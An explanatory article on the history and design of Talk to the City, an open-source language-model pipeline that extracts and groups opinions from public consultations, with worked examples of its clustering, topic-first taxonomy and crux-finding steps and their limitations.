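# Bruno Marnette and the design of Talk to the City, a language-model pipeline for public input

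## What Talk to the City is and who made it

Talk to the City is an open-source program that turns large collections of free-text opinion into a structured report. The input can be survey answers, social media posts or interview transcripts. The program uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to pick out opinions, group similar ones under headings and link each opinion to the words it is based on. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a non-profit research lab, has developed the tool since 2023. Bruno Marnette led the team for at least part of the early period.

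### Votes and free text

A government or trade union that wants to know what its people think usually has to choose between reach and detail. An opinion poll reaches thousands of people but asks narrow questions, often with slanted wording. A focus group lets people explain themselves at length, but includes only a few of them. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024), Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie, both of AOI, write that existing methods "must trade off scale for qualitative detail", which they attribute to the limits of what human analysts can process. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the same trade-off in more formal kinds of consultation. Citizens' juries reason well but involve few people, while referendums and public comment periods involve many people shallowly. Even local consultations can be large.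 Fort Collins, Colorado, received over 4,000 long written responses on one land-use dispute.

Polis, an older open-source consultation tool, avoids the reading problem by collecting votes. Participants see short statements one at a time and vote to agree or disagree. TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes a Taiwanese consultation with a typical statement, "AI development should be slowed down by governments". The votes form a table with one row per person and one column per statement, and the software groups people with similar rows. Organisers can then see which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Taiwan's vTaiwan project made the method famous in 2015, when it consulted taxi drivers, Uber passengers and others on rules for ride-hailing.

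Free text produces no such table. Before counting opinions, a person or a program has to identify which remarks concern the same thing and whether they agree. If 40 out of 100 respondents bring up bus fares, the other 60 may agree with them, disagree, or never have thought about it, whereas 60 votes against a Polis statement all express disagreement. But free text lets respondents choose their own subject and give their own reasons. Turan also criticized Polis in a meeting with Taiwanese officials. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' record of the meeting, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, he found its way of collecting data "incredibly path dependent", with the conclusions more or less in place early on.

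Large language models make it practical to use free-text responses. They are trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and this training enables them to summarise, sort and rephrase passages they have never seen. A user instructs the model with a prompt, which contains instructions in ordinary language ("list the opinions in this comment") and the material to work on. Many language tools also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "The bus never comes on time" and "public transport here is unreliable" have no words in common, but their embeddings are close, and a program can detect this with arithmetic.

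In Talk to the City, a comment is one row of input, such as a survey answer or a passage of an interview. A claim is a short statement of one opinion that the language model extracts from a comment. The first open-source version uses the term "arguments" for claims and groups them by their embeddings. In later versions, the model first writes a list of topics and then sorts the claims into those topics.

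### Who did what

The philosopher Anders Sandberg credits the idea for Talk to the City to Peter Eckersley, the computer scientist who co-founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI). Eckersley died in September 2022. AOI's *Process Card* (2024), a standard-form description of the tool that the lab updated in May 2024, dates the design to February 2023, so other people turned the idea into software.

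Marnette was one of them. An archived product page, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, lists his name and an AOI email address under the heading "Team Lead". The page has no date, but AOI must have written it before May 2024, because it lists a report on interviews with activists in Michigan as "coming soon", and the process card already contains results from those interviews.

On the same page, AOI presented the tool as a proof of concept that it was trying out on tweets, blog posts, Polis consultations and video interviews. The team wanted to learn whether the language models of the day were already reliable enough to help, and what sort of interface best lets a reader make sense of a large body of opinion. It also wanted to learn how to reduce the safety and quality problems that come with such models, and how to work with other researchers and be useful to them. On safety and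 quality, Turan and McKenzie point out that training a model to be less offensive may also distort its account of what people said, because a faithful summary has to include opinions that many readers would find immoral.

The page does not attribute these questions, or any part of the design, to Marnette personally, and later documents do not mention him. In the process card, the AI Objectives Institute names a team of seven: McKenzie, Stacey Svetlichnaya, Brandon Perry, Emre Turan, Pawel Sisiak, Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher. This list cannot be complete, because the card covers the design from February 2023 onwards and Marnette led the team at some point during that period.

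The June 2024 paper lists only Turan and McKenzie in its byline, but it repeats several sentences from the product page almost word for word, including the one about arranging similar arguments into "clusters and subclusters". AOI's staff evidently treated their descriptions of the tool as shared text. A byline on one of these texts is therefore weak evidence of who first wrote a passage, and even weaker evidence of who first had the idea.

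There are few other traces of Marnette at AOI, and they have little to do with Talk to the City. In the conversation at Taiwan's ministry, somebody remarks that "Bruno" is interested in incentives. The transcript attributes the remark to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, but the speaker was more likely Turan, because the same person had just mentioned "Colleen too from our team". AOI also hosted a separate prototype on the code-sharing site GitHub, with "moral graphs" in its name and the description "Bruno's Moral Learning Hackathon", last changed in April 2024. Marnette's colleagues gave the public presentations of Talk to the City. Turan demonstrated it in Taiwan, and McKenzie spoke about it in a workshop recording from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, titled *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*.

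His earlier career is harder to establish because the records under his name do not mention AOI. A Bruno Marnette published research at Oxford on schema mappings, the rules for moving data from a database with one structure into a database with another. This work includes a conference paper, *Generalized schema-mappings* (Marnette, 2009), and a thesis, *Tractable schema mappings under oblivious termination* (Marnette, 2010). The financial-data site Zonebourse, in *Historique de carrière de Bruno Marnette*, lists a Bruno Marnette as co-founder of two London companies. It lists him as technical head of the software consultancy Enki Labs from January 2015 to July 2016, and as chief executive of Prodo Tech, which applied machine learning to reading and correcting computer code. The name is uncommon and this background would suit the job, so it is plausible, though not certain, that all these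 records concern the same man.

This evidence supports crediting Marnette only with leading the team in the tool's early phase. The pipeline, its prompts, its code and the four research questions are the team's work.

### From an internal prototype to a hosted service

AOI announced the project in 2023 in *Introducing Talk To the City: Collective Deliberation at Scale*. An academic review from that October, *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), cites the announcement. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a grant-maker concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an award of $500,000 to AOI for Talk to the City and a second project, Moral Mirror. The grant page, *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), describes the lab as a network of volunteer researchers from leading AI companies working with product builders and experts in psychology,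 political theory and economics.

In a meeting that seems to date from autumn 2023, Turan showed Tang and Tang's staff the two versions of the software that existed then. The older, internal version was based on a literal reading of the tool's name. A user could open a cluster of similar opinions and chat with a language model that had been given the cluster's contents. Turan raised the question of whether the AI would represent the community accurately and answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not." He had also watched people try the chat and found that they did not know what to ask.

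AOI left the chat out of the public release, along with other features that Turan considered unfinished. It also dropped the second level of clusters, which he thought unnecessary for a small dataset. Turan said the lab could have opened its old code to everyone but chose to start a new public repository (a shared folder of code with its full history) and carry features over as they proved useful. Tang's main request was to make importing data easier. It took too much technical skill, and Tang wanted public servants to be able to set up a report by themselves, as they would a Google Form.

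The public repository, talk-to-the-city-reports, contains two successive pipelines. The first, Scatter, extracts arguments and draws them as a map of dots. The second, Turbo, is a tool for building pipelines and puts the list of topics first. Turbo partly meets Tang's wish. The AI Objectives Institute's (AOI's) *tttc-turbo documentation* describes three kinds of user: the anonymous viewer, who only needs a web browser; the "reporter", who gathers the data, uploads it as a spreadsheet file and presses a button; and the engineer, who builds the pipelines. AOI assumes that the reporter has no technical training, but the reporter must still supply a key to OpenAI's paid service. By May 2024, some less technical users had told AOI that they found uploading a file and editing a prompt intimidating.

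AOI released this repository under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the modified code. A copy of the lab's GitHub page from about November 2024 lists the repository's last change as 29 August 2024.

Work had by then moved to another repository, tttc-light-js, which the process card already links in May 2024. Its original description was "trying a js-only approach", meaning that the team would write everything in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The team later added a separate Python server to handle calls to the language model. GainForest's *Talk to the City*, the introduction to that organisation's copy of the code, describes this server as new and warns of heavy construction work. By September 2025 the structure had settled into a web front end, a back-end server and the Python service, as described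 in the repository's own introduction, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, which also records 11 contributors. AOI now abbreviates the name to T3C and runs the program as a hosted service, so users no longer need to install anything.

### What AOI built it for

In the process card, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) names group leaders as the main users. Their groups can be small, such as a union, or large, such as the public served by a government agency. They also include DAOs, online organisations whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. The tool suits discussions where the most important topics are unknown or disputed, and where leaders do not want to impose a frame by asking narrow questions. AOI gives the example of a union asking its members what the priorities for better working conditions should be. The tool is also cheaper than the alternative,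 a team of analysts. Processing about 100 paragraph-length answers usually cost less than $10 in model fees.

AOI says that Talk to the City is not a voting system and should not be used where organisations need secure, validated results, such as in a ballot that checks each voter's identity. AOI also rules it out for complex quantitative data, because it offers only basic charts. By design, the tool analyses what people have said but gives them little opportunity to answer one another. An AOI speaker in a transcript on SayIt called it "a discourse analysis tool" and said that the lab had not yet built the loop that would feed results back into an ongoing conversation.

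The card also lists conditions that no software can guarantee. Whoever commissions a report has to survey a reasonably representative sample and define the subject clearly enough to get useful answers. Readers should take the results as "accurate but not precise". If the people who chose to write in are unusual, a report can represent every comment accurately and still mislead readers about the population.

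Organisations of quite different sizes have tried the tool. In the PL Network directory, AOI mentions Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the Mina Foundation (which supports a blockchain project) and activist groups in the United States. Users in Japan ran it in May 2024 on public comments about AI and copyright that the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected, according to *Talk to the City*, a set of notes by nishio, one of those users.

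AOI still described the tool as alpha-stage software that month, after eight months of pilot studies. Two years later, in May 2026, Weinberg named it alongside Polis as an example of platforms that can condense thousands of contributions into themes. This suggests that specialists regard it as a current tool, but it doesn't show how many organisations use it.

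## How the first version extracts arguments and groups them by similarity

Scatter, the first public pipeline, runs from a single Python script. The user supplies a CSV file (a plain-text spreadsheet) with columns for each comment's id and text. The script produces a web page that maps each argument as a dot. Hirokazu Nishio, a Japanese developer who used Scatter on several large datasets in 2024, explains how it works in more detail in his talks and notes than AOI does on its product page.

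| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One comment | A list of zero or more arguments |
| Embedding | One argument | A list of numbers |
| Clustering | All the embeddings | A group for each argument |
| Projection | All the embeddings | A position on a flat map for each argument |
| Keywords | The arguments in each group | Words typical of that group |
| Labelling | The arguments in one group | A label and a short commentary |
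| Publication | Everything above | A static web page |

### Extracting the arguments

Scatter sends each comment to a language model with a prompt that includes a few worked examples. In 2024 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The model returns a list of arguments in JSON, a text format that other programs can read reliably. One comment can therefore produce several arguments, as Nishio (2024) noted in a talk at Cybozu Labs.

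The following example is invented, including the model's replies. A city asks residents about its night buses and receives three comments.

| Comment | Arguments extracted |
|---|---|
| "Every half hour please, not every hour. And put lights at the stops, it's pitch dark." | "Night buses should run every half hour"; "Night bus stops should have lights" |
| "I finish work at 2 and wait ages in the rain. More buses!!" | "The city should run more night buses" |
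| "lol just saw this survey on my way home" | (empty list) |

The later steps work on the three arguments. The third comment produced none, so it has no dot on the map and does not affect the groups. Nishio explains in *Talk to the City Extraction Steps* that extraction therefore works as a filter, which is especially useful for posts from X (formerly Twitter), where much of the material is irrelevant. The pipeline does not need a separate rule to remove such posts.

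In one dataset that Nishio (2024) describes in *2024-11-22 Cybozu Labs Study Session*, 18,129 posts from X yielded 7,574 arguments. If the model processed all of those posts, at least 10,555 of them (58%) yielded no arguments. People who write to a government consultation tend to have more to say, and the copyright consultation that Nishio analysed in May 2024 yielded almost three arguments per person.

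The filter's accuracy depends on the model's judgement. A sarcastic comment such as "Lovely, another hour in the dark" contains a complaint about the buses, but a weak model might return an empty list. Discarded comments don't appear on the map, so a reader of the map could not notice the loss. To find such errors, someone would have to read the comments in the CSV file that produced no arguments.

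Before language models, analysts typically split text into words and counted them. Japanese has no spaces between words, so they relied on a separate program to split the text, and they could not easily control what it counted as a word. With Scatter, the analyst describes in ordinary language what to extract. Nishio points out that a strict enough prompt could make the model choose from a fixed list of options, as in a multiple-choice survey.

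### Measuring similarity

Scatter next turns each argument into an embedding. The ones in Nishio's experiments have 1,536 numbers for the copyright consultation and 3,072 for the posts from X, which he embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. In Talk to the City, closeness means cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ with $n$ numbers each, the cosine similarity is

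$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i^2}}$$

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0.

Suppose the bus arguments had embeddings of only two numbers: (3, 1) for buses every half hour, (4, 2) for more buses and (1, 3) for lights at the stops. The first two have a similarity of 14/√200, or about 0.99. The first and third have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.60. A clustering program would group the two arguments about frequency together, even though they came from different people and only one mentions an interval.

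This kind of similarity mostly reflects subject matter. "The city should run fewer night buses" would probably lie close to "The city should run more night buses", since the two sentences differ by one word. A group of nearby dots may therefore include arguments from people who disagree.

### Forming the groups and drawing the map

Scatter does much of its grouping with BERTopic, an open-source program that finds topics in collections of documents. In *BERTopic*, Grootendorst (2022) describes embedding the documents, reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions, clustering them and then finding the words that characterise each cluster. The reduction helps because, as the number of dimensions rises, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, so distance becomes much less useful for telling which documents are similar.

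Scatter does this reduction with UMAP, a method published in 2018, which it also uses to give each argument two coordinates for the map. Polis uses an older method, principal component analysis (PCA), which Nishio compares to turning an object to see it from its widest side. He compares UMAP to pressing a rubber sheet onto the object to capture its shape. Because the sheet bends, being further left or higher up on a UMAP map has no fixed meaning.

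UMAP can also create clumps that do not exist in the original data. Nishio found this when he mapped the votes of 3,970 people on 84 questions from a Japanese election project. Some clumps that looked dense on the map were widely scattered in the full data, and most of the intricate shapes around them came from unanswered questions. Text embeddings have no unanswered questions, so Scatter does not have that particular problem, but Nishio's result is still a reason to read the arguments in a striking clump and check that they are similar.

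In *Deep Cluster Extraction*, Nishio (2024) is inconsistent about which algorithm assigns the final groups. He writes that Talk to the City uses HDBSCAN, which finds regions where points lie densely together, determines the number of clusters itself, and leaves isolated points ungrouped. But he also describes Talk to the City as dividing the whole dataset into a specified number of groups.

In his November 2024 talk, Nishio says the visualisation uses a different algorithm, spectral clustering. It treats the data as a network in which similar points have strong links, and cuts the network where the links are weak. The user has to choose the number of clusters beforehand; the default is eight in a widely used Python version, according to scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.cluster.SpectralClustering*. Most likely, HDBSCAN runs as part of BERTopic while spectral clustering assigns the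 groups that readers see. That would fit both of Nishio's statements and his observation that every argument on the map belongs to a group.

With two groups, the bus arguments would split into frequency and lighting. If a fourth resident asked for cheaper taxis, spectral clustering would have to put that argument in one of the two groups or merge them to give it its own, while HDBSCAN could leave it ungrouped.

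### Keywords, labels and the finished page

Scatter finds each group's typical words with TF-IDF, a standard way to score how important a word is to a document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that document and rare elsewhere. For a term $t$ and a document $d$, the classic formula is

$$W_{t,d}=tf_{t,d}\cdot\log\frac{N}{df_t}$$

Here $tf_{t,d}$ is how often the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $df_t$ is the number of documents that contain the term. BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and changes the second factor. For a cluster $c$, Grootendorst gives

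$$W_{t,c}=tf_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

where $A$ is the average number of words per cluster and $tf_t$ is how often the term occurs in all clusters together.

In the bus example, the frequency cluster has 14 words and the lighting cluster has 6, so $A$ is 10. "Run" occurs twice, both times in the frequency cluster, and scores 2 · log(1 + 10/2), or 3.58 with natural logarithms. "Night" also occurs twice there, but it scores only 2.93 because it occurs once in the lighting cluster too. In the lighting cluster, "lights" scores 2.40 and "night" only 1.47, so the formula produces sensible keywords without any information about buses.

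A list of keywords makes a poor heading, so a language model writes a label and a commentary for each group. This step depends heavily on the clustering, because if a group contains arguments on two unrelated subjects, the model must either cover both in one text or ignore one.

Finally, the script builds the page with React, a common toolkit for web interfaces, and saves it as static HTML. Nishio hosted his reports on GitHub Pages, a free service for simple websites. Visitors open a finished file, so reading a report adds no further model fees.

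### Scatter in Japan

Nishio had heard of Talk to the City in 2023 but, he writes in *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, had left it alone because it looked like a lot of trouble. He returned to it after Haruyuki Seki, of the civic-technology group Code for Japan, brought it up in a conversation with Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and author who was about to run for governor of Tokyo.

On 31 May 2024, Nishio published his Scatter report on the AI and copyright consultation. The run extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people (Nishio 2024, *TTTC*). Anno responded that this kind of analysis should be used more widely on public comments, and he announced his candidacy six days later.

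Anno's campaign used the tool for what it called "broad listening". This is the reverse of broadcasting, since many people speak and one person or office takes in what they say. The team collected public posts from X and published its first report, on reactions to his candidacy, on 12 June. A second report, on the issues before the Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly, followed on 15 June. The reports served both the public and the campaign's policy team. In an interview that Nishio quotes in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, he later told Anno that people who had looked at the dots had nowhere to meet and discuss them.

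Nippon TV used the method that October for the general election. Its programme *news zero* worked with Anno to map over 38,000 posts from X, according to Nishio's *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening* (2024). The developers adapted the code to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and to force the model to reply in valid JSON. The broadcaster also had to explain to viewers what the clusters contained, which had been less necessary for the campaign.

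### Small, dense clusters

Nishio's main criticism of Scatter, which came from his work on the election data, is that dividing arguments into a handful of groups can put borders where there is no natural gap. The map suits data that form separate clusters, but the embeddings of the 7,574 arguments formed one large mass with a few denser spots. *pTTTC2024-11-12* (Nishio, 2024) reports that the groups then mixed several topics, and that a commentary could appear next to arguments about something quite different. An unusual point made by a dozen people can also go unnoticed in a group of a thousand.

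*Should UMAP results be clustered?* (2024) argues that assigning every point to a group adds a needless difficulty. The map already shows the whole dataset, so the commentary could cover just the densest clumps. Many arguments lie between two subjects, and a sharp border between groups misrepresents them.

Nishio's fix keeps Scatter's arguments and embeddings but changes how the arguments are grouped. He ran HDBSCAN on the full 3,072-number embeddings with a minimum cluster size of 5 and a maximum of 30. It found 79 clusters containing 739 arguments, 9.8% of the total, and treated the rest as noise. On the copyright data, the same approach found 48 clusters. He asked ChatGPT which of these added a perspective the others lacked, and it chose, among others, a cluster about illegal material in AI training data. This concern is distinct from copyright, and a map with a few large groups could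 easily hide it.

The dense clusters save reading time. On the ordinary map, a reader sees one argument at a time by pointing at a dot, and has to pick dots more or less at random or go through all 7,000. The clusters let a reader go through 79 groups instead and see 5 to 30 similar opinions side by side, which Nishio considers more persuasive than a single example.

The method discards about nine arguments in ten, and its results depend on the settings and the size of the dataset. A random sample of 1,000 arguments gave 10 clusters with the minimum size set to 5, and 38 with it set to 2. With a minimum of 5, an opinion that only three people hold would not appear, however original it was. Nishio still prefers the map for a first overview and does not regard the dense clusters as a replacement for it. He relied on his own reading of the output and did not test whether other readers understood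 more with one display than with the other.

Nishio also doubts that distance between embeddings is enough to group arguments well. He compares the task to the KJ method, in which people write observations on cards and group them by hand, looking for connections that are not obvious at first. A card may stay on its own, but it would be a failure if 90% of them did. A person might connect two arguments because they share an underlying cause, even if their embeddings are far apart. Nishio suggests having a language model look for such relationships, but he had not yet tried this.

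### The Japanese successor

Official use grew in 2025. On 31 January the Tokyo Metropolitan Government announced that it had updated its long-term strategy after analysing 27,915 opinions with Talk to the City and similar methods, according to *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング* (2025), a page of project notes. Anno was by then an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, the city's digital-services body.

In March 2025 Anno's team released its own tool, kouchou-ai, whose name combines the Japanese for "broad listening" with "AI". It reuses part of Talk to the City. Nishio (2025), in *public information AI*, lists the main additions: groups within groups that a reader can open level by level, and a function that extracts dense clusters. These supplement the overall map, which the team kept. The team also wanted local officials to be able to use the tool, so they can upload a CSV file and change the settings on an administration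 page instead of running a script. For later versions the developers planned a defence against "majority attacks". Without one, an organised group can create its own dense cluster on the map by submitting the same opinion hundreds of times.

Presentation remained difficult. In August 2025, developers spent three weeks trying different displays on a fixed dataset, as they recorded in *Regular Wide-ranging AI Development* (2025). Local government had meanwhile begun to use the tool. The Hiroshima AI Lab's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, *2025年度 AIラボ年次報告書* by 江盛, 大島 and colleagues, has a chapter of about 20 pages on kouchou-ai.

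## How later versions list topics first and sort claims into them

The Japanese developers kept Scatter's map and added to it, but AOI had already switched to a different method. In its later pipelines, a language model first reads all the comments and writes a taxonomy of topics and subtopics. The model then extracts the claims and files each one under a subtopic, so the groups no longer depend on embeddings.

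### Four steps

Turan and McKenzie describe the process as they ran it in their case studies, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. They first sent the model the full text of every response in a single request, and it returned the taxonomy.

The second step sends the model a separate request for each response. Each request contains the response and the taxonomy, and the model extracts the main claims. It also returns each claim's subtopic and the passage that supports the claim.

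In the next step, deduplication, the model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing. A merged claim keeps all its quotes, so if 12 people ask for lights at bus stops in different words, the reader should see one claim with 12 quotes. Finally, the program puts the topics with the most claims first, draws charts and builds the web page.

The AI Objectives Institute has not described this order consistently. Its process card of May 2024 puts extraction first and a two-level clustering of similar statements second. Even Turan and McKenzie introduce their four steps with a sentence that puts clustering last. That sentence comes from the product page and fits the internal version that Turan demonstrated in Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' record, that version extracted arguments (191 in his example), turned them into embeddings,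 clustered them and then labelled the clusters. The process card probably repeats the old description too.

The software is better evidence that the topics come first. The *AI Pipeline Engineering Guide #1* for tttc-turbo describes an argument extractor that takes the list of topics as an input, so the list has to exist before extraction starts. Nishio saw the same order when he tried Turbo, and noted that its algorithm was completely different from Scatter's.

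### Turbo's building blocks

Turbo shows each step as a box, or node, on a canvas. The user drags nodes into place, draws lines between them and picks the source of each input from a menu. A basic pipeline has five main nodes, plus one that holds the user's OpenAI key.

| Node | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | A spreadsheet file | The comments |
| Cluster Extraction | The comments | Topics and subtopics with short descriptions |
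| Argument Extraction | The comments and the topics | Claims, each under a subtopic |
| Merge | The topics and the claims | One combined set of data |
| Report | The combined data | The finished page |

Two of the names, Cluster Extraction and Merge, are misleading. In Cluster Extraction, a language model writes the list of topics without any clustering in Scatter's sense. Merge attaches the claims to the topics so that the report can display both, but it doesn't combine equivalent claims. The basic pipeline in the guide has no separate node for deduplication, so a user who built only that pipeline would probably get a more repetitive report than Turan and McKenzie's.

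The pipeline also has a Grid node, which displays the data at any point. tttc-turbo has users run Cluster Extraction by itself and look at the topics in a grid before they add the next node. This is sensible because replacing a bad taxonomy takes one request at that stage, but many more once the model has sorted every comment into it.

AOI wrote the guide for technically confident users but promised that they would need no coding experience. Even Nishio had trouble changing the number of topics, because the settings box ran off the edge of the screen. Turbo also required a key for Pinecone, an outside database service that he was not using. He looked for Scatter's map of dots but found no node for it.

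### The hosted version

T3C replaces the canvas with a form. The user enters a title, a description and a key for the model, and uploads a CSV file. The web client sends these to the server, which passes the language-model work to the Python service. The server then saves the finished report as a data file on Google's cloud storage, and the client turns that file into a page. According to the AI Objectives Institute's installation instructions, a run takes 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and anyone who sets up their own copy should make the storage publicly readable so that browsers can load the reports. An organisation with sensitive responses would need to consider this before uploading them.

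Each row of the file needs an id and a comment. For interviews, it can also have the participant's name, a link to a video and a timestamp, so that a reader can go from a claim to the moment the person said it. In the later introduction to the code, the AI Objectives Institute shows a file with only an id, a name and a comment, and supplies 500 Reddit posts about climate change for practice.

The user can separately edit four prompts, which cover general instructions for the model, the taxonomy, claim extraction and deduplication. By AOI's 2024 figure, processing about 100 responses usually cost under $10, or less than about 10 cents each. The model processes every response at least twice, and it processes the taxonomy again with each response, so a long list of topics makes the run more expensive.

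AOI found four settings most useful to change:

- the number of topics and subtopics
- suggested themes for the top-level topics
- the length of the quotes
- how readily the model merges similar claims

Users change these by rewriting instructions in the prompts. In a trial with the Mina Foundation, where members commented on governance proposals, Turan and McKenzie found the topics clear and distinct, but the quotes were often too short to show why a member held an opinion. Suggesting themes imposes the kind of frame that AOI designed the tool to avoid.

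### The bus comments again

From the three invented comments on night buses, a topic-first pipeline might produce the following.

| Topic | Subtopic | Claim | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus service | Frequency | Night buses should run every half hour | "Every half hour please, not every hour" |
| Night bus service | Frequency | The city should run more night buses | "More buses!!" |
| Bus stops | Lighting | Night bus stops should have lights | "put lights at the stops, it's pitch dark" |

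The groups are the same as Scatter's, and the third comment again produces nothing. But the headings here are created before the claims, while Scatter labels its groups last.

The fourth resident's request for cheaper taxis, which was difficult for Scatter, should be easier to handle here because the model reads the comment before writing the taxonomy and can add a topic for taxis. It would probably do so with only four comments, but with 4,000 comments and a limit on the number of topics, it might well leave taxis out.

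Deduplication requires judging whether two claims are similar enough to merge, a step Scatter doesn't have. "Every half hour" and "more night buses" are close, so a model told to merge freely might combine them. If it kept the more specific wording, the report would show two people asking for a half-hourly service when only one did.

The taxonomy may also influence what the model extracts. If it included a subtopic for shelters, the model might treat the remark about waiting in the rain as a request for a shelter, although the resident asked only for more buses. Scatter extracts arguments without a list of topics, which should make that mistake less likely. This is an inference from the design, and in May 2024 AOI was still comparing its reports with the results of older methods such as topic modelling and clustering.

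### Looking for disagreement

Like Scatter, the topic-first pipeline can put opposite opinions together. Calls for more night buses and calls for fewer both go under Frequency, and a reader who sees 40 claims under that heading can't tell how the 40 people divide. At the meeting in Taiwan, Turan and Tang both wanted software that could find the "crux" of a disagreement, the point that decides which side a person takes. Without it, Tang said, "this is just a glorified focus group basically". Turan had already tried putting people in touch over the cruxes in a set of interviews from Michigan, and was delighted with the result.

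The process card lists suggested cruxes among the tool's outputs. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, an AOI write-up most likely from November 2024, explains how to find them and describes the method as a prototype and an optional stage. For each subtopic, the model receives all the claims with the names of the people who made them. It writes one new statement that would divide those people as evenly as possible, lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains its reasoning. These lists are predictions, since nobody has asked the participants about the new statement.

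A further calculation compares the cruxes in pairs. For cruxes $i$ and $j$, each speaker $s$ gets a score:

$$d_s(i,j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ agrees with both or disagrees with both}\\ 0.5 & \text{if the opinion of } s \text{ on either is unknown}\\ 1 & \text{if } s \text{ agrees with one and disagrees with the other}\end{cases}$$

Adding up the scores of all speakers gives one cell of what AOI calls a controversy matrix. The matrix measures how far speakers' positions on one statement differ from their positions on another, so despite its name, it doesn't show which statements divide people most. Suppose ten residents split five against five over more buses, and split over higher fares to pay for them with the same people on each side. The pair scores 0, because every resident takes the same position on both statements. A pair that none of them mentioned scores 5. To find the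 most divisive statements, a reader needs AOI's other table, which can sort the cruxes by how many speakers agree or disagree.

AOI tried the method on essays about AI by up to ten authors or groups of authors. Some of the cruxes it produced made sense, such as whether "the potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks", a question that divides people in that debate. Others were near-duplicates, and some less popular subtopics had two speakers or fewer, too few to divide usefully.

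One error came from the extraction step, much earlier in the pipeline. The model placed the researcher Katja Grace on one side of a crux because of a claim that work on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment. AOI traced the claim to her essay, where it appeared in a list of other people's opinions that she was responding to. The extraction step had treated it as her own view. The same error would occur in public consultations, because people often repeat an argument to reject it.

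It is doubtful whether this stage became a regular part of T3C. The installation instructions list four prompts, none of them for this stage, and AOI's September 2025 introduction to the code does not mention disagreement. Neither omission proves that the feature is missing, but the evidence supports calling it only a prototype.

### Where the taxonomy can fail

Every later step depends on a list of topics that the model wrote in one go. This seems to create three weaknesses, although AOI does not present them as findings.

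A model's context window limits how much text it can process in one request. Scatter processes comments one at a time, so only the budget limits how many it can handle. Basing a taxonomy on the full text requires fitting all of that text into the context window.

The taxonomy may also leave out a view that few people hold. If three residents out of 2,000 want to bring dogs on the bus, the model may not create a subtopic for dogs. When it later reaches those comments, it can file the claims under a subtopic such as passenger comfort or skip them. Scatter's map would still show the three arguments as dots, although a reader might never point at them.

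The third problem is that duplicate claims can end up in different subtopics. One resident's request for lights may go under Lighting and another's under Personal safety. The model compares claims only within a subtopic, so it does not detect this duplication, and each claim looks less popular than it is. AOI estimated in May 2024 that up to 10% of extracted opinions repeated another opinion in the same topic or were in the wrong topic. Some of those repeats may have survived because they were in different subtopics.

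### Taiwan's AI Assembly

The largest body of text in Turan and McKenzie's case studies came from Taiwan's AI Assembly, a series of five workshops led by the Taiwan AI Academy in 2023. More than 400 people took part, and the organisers collected over 2,000 opinions. Each workshop covered one subject: language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, education, or Web3 (online services built on blockchains).

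The organisers transcribed the discussions, sorted the opinions under five questions drawn from interviews with experts, and used GPT-4 to condense them. Talk to the City was used afterwards, alongside Polis and manual review. Turan and McKenzie write that the tool analysed the discussion transcripts, but the order of these steps leaves some doubt about how much of the original wording it received. If it worked from the condensed opinions, GPT-4 had already removed some of the detail.

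The report had a topic for each workshop's subject and others that ran across several workshops, including "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society". Turan and McKenzie regard this as an advantage because they expect that a human analyst would have organised the report around the five official subjects. That is plausible, but they did not have an analyst write one for comparison. These two headings also sound so alike that a reader could reasonably wonder how they differ.

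The subtopics had the same problem. Under "Future Prospects and Challenges", the model listed both "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience". On close reading, the claims did differ, since one group was about what taking part might lead to and the other was about how it had felt. But the model kept so many such distinctions that it reached the maximum of ten subtopics per topic, and the report became hard to skim.

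A lower limit would shorten the report, but Turan and McKenzie found that it also makes the model merge different ideas. One version contained the claim "Technological advancements may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital". Of the speakers quoted under it, one asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer trips to hospital for patients, and another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany them. Turan and McKenzie describe this as confusing hospital visits with social visits. The merged claim is not quite what either speaker said, and it turns two questions into a prediction. Readers could spot the problem only by checking the quotes.

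They kept the long lists in this report, choosing clarity over brevity, because its readers did not need a short summary. They suggest that a separate report for each workshop might be better in other cases. That would give the model less varied material to organise, but would lose the themes that ran across the workshops, which were the most interesting result.

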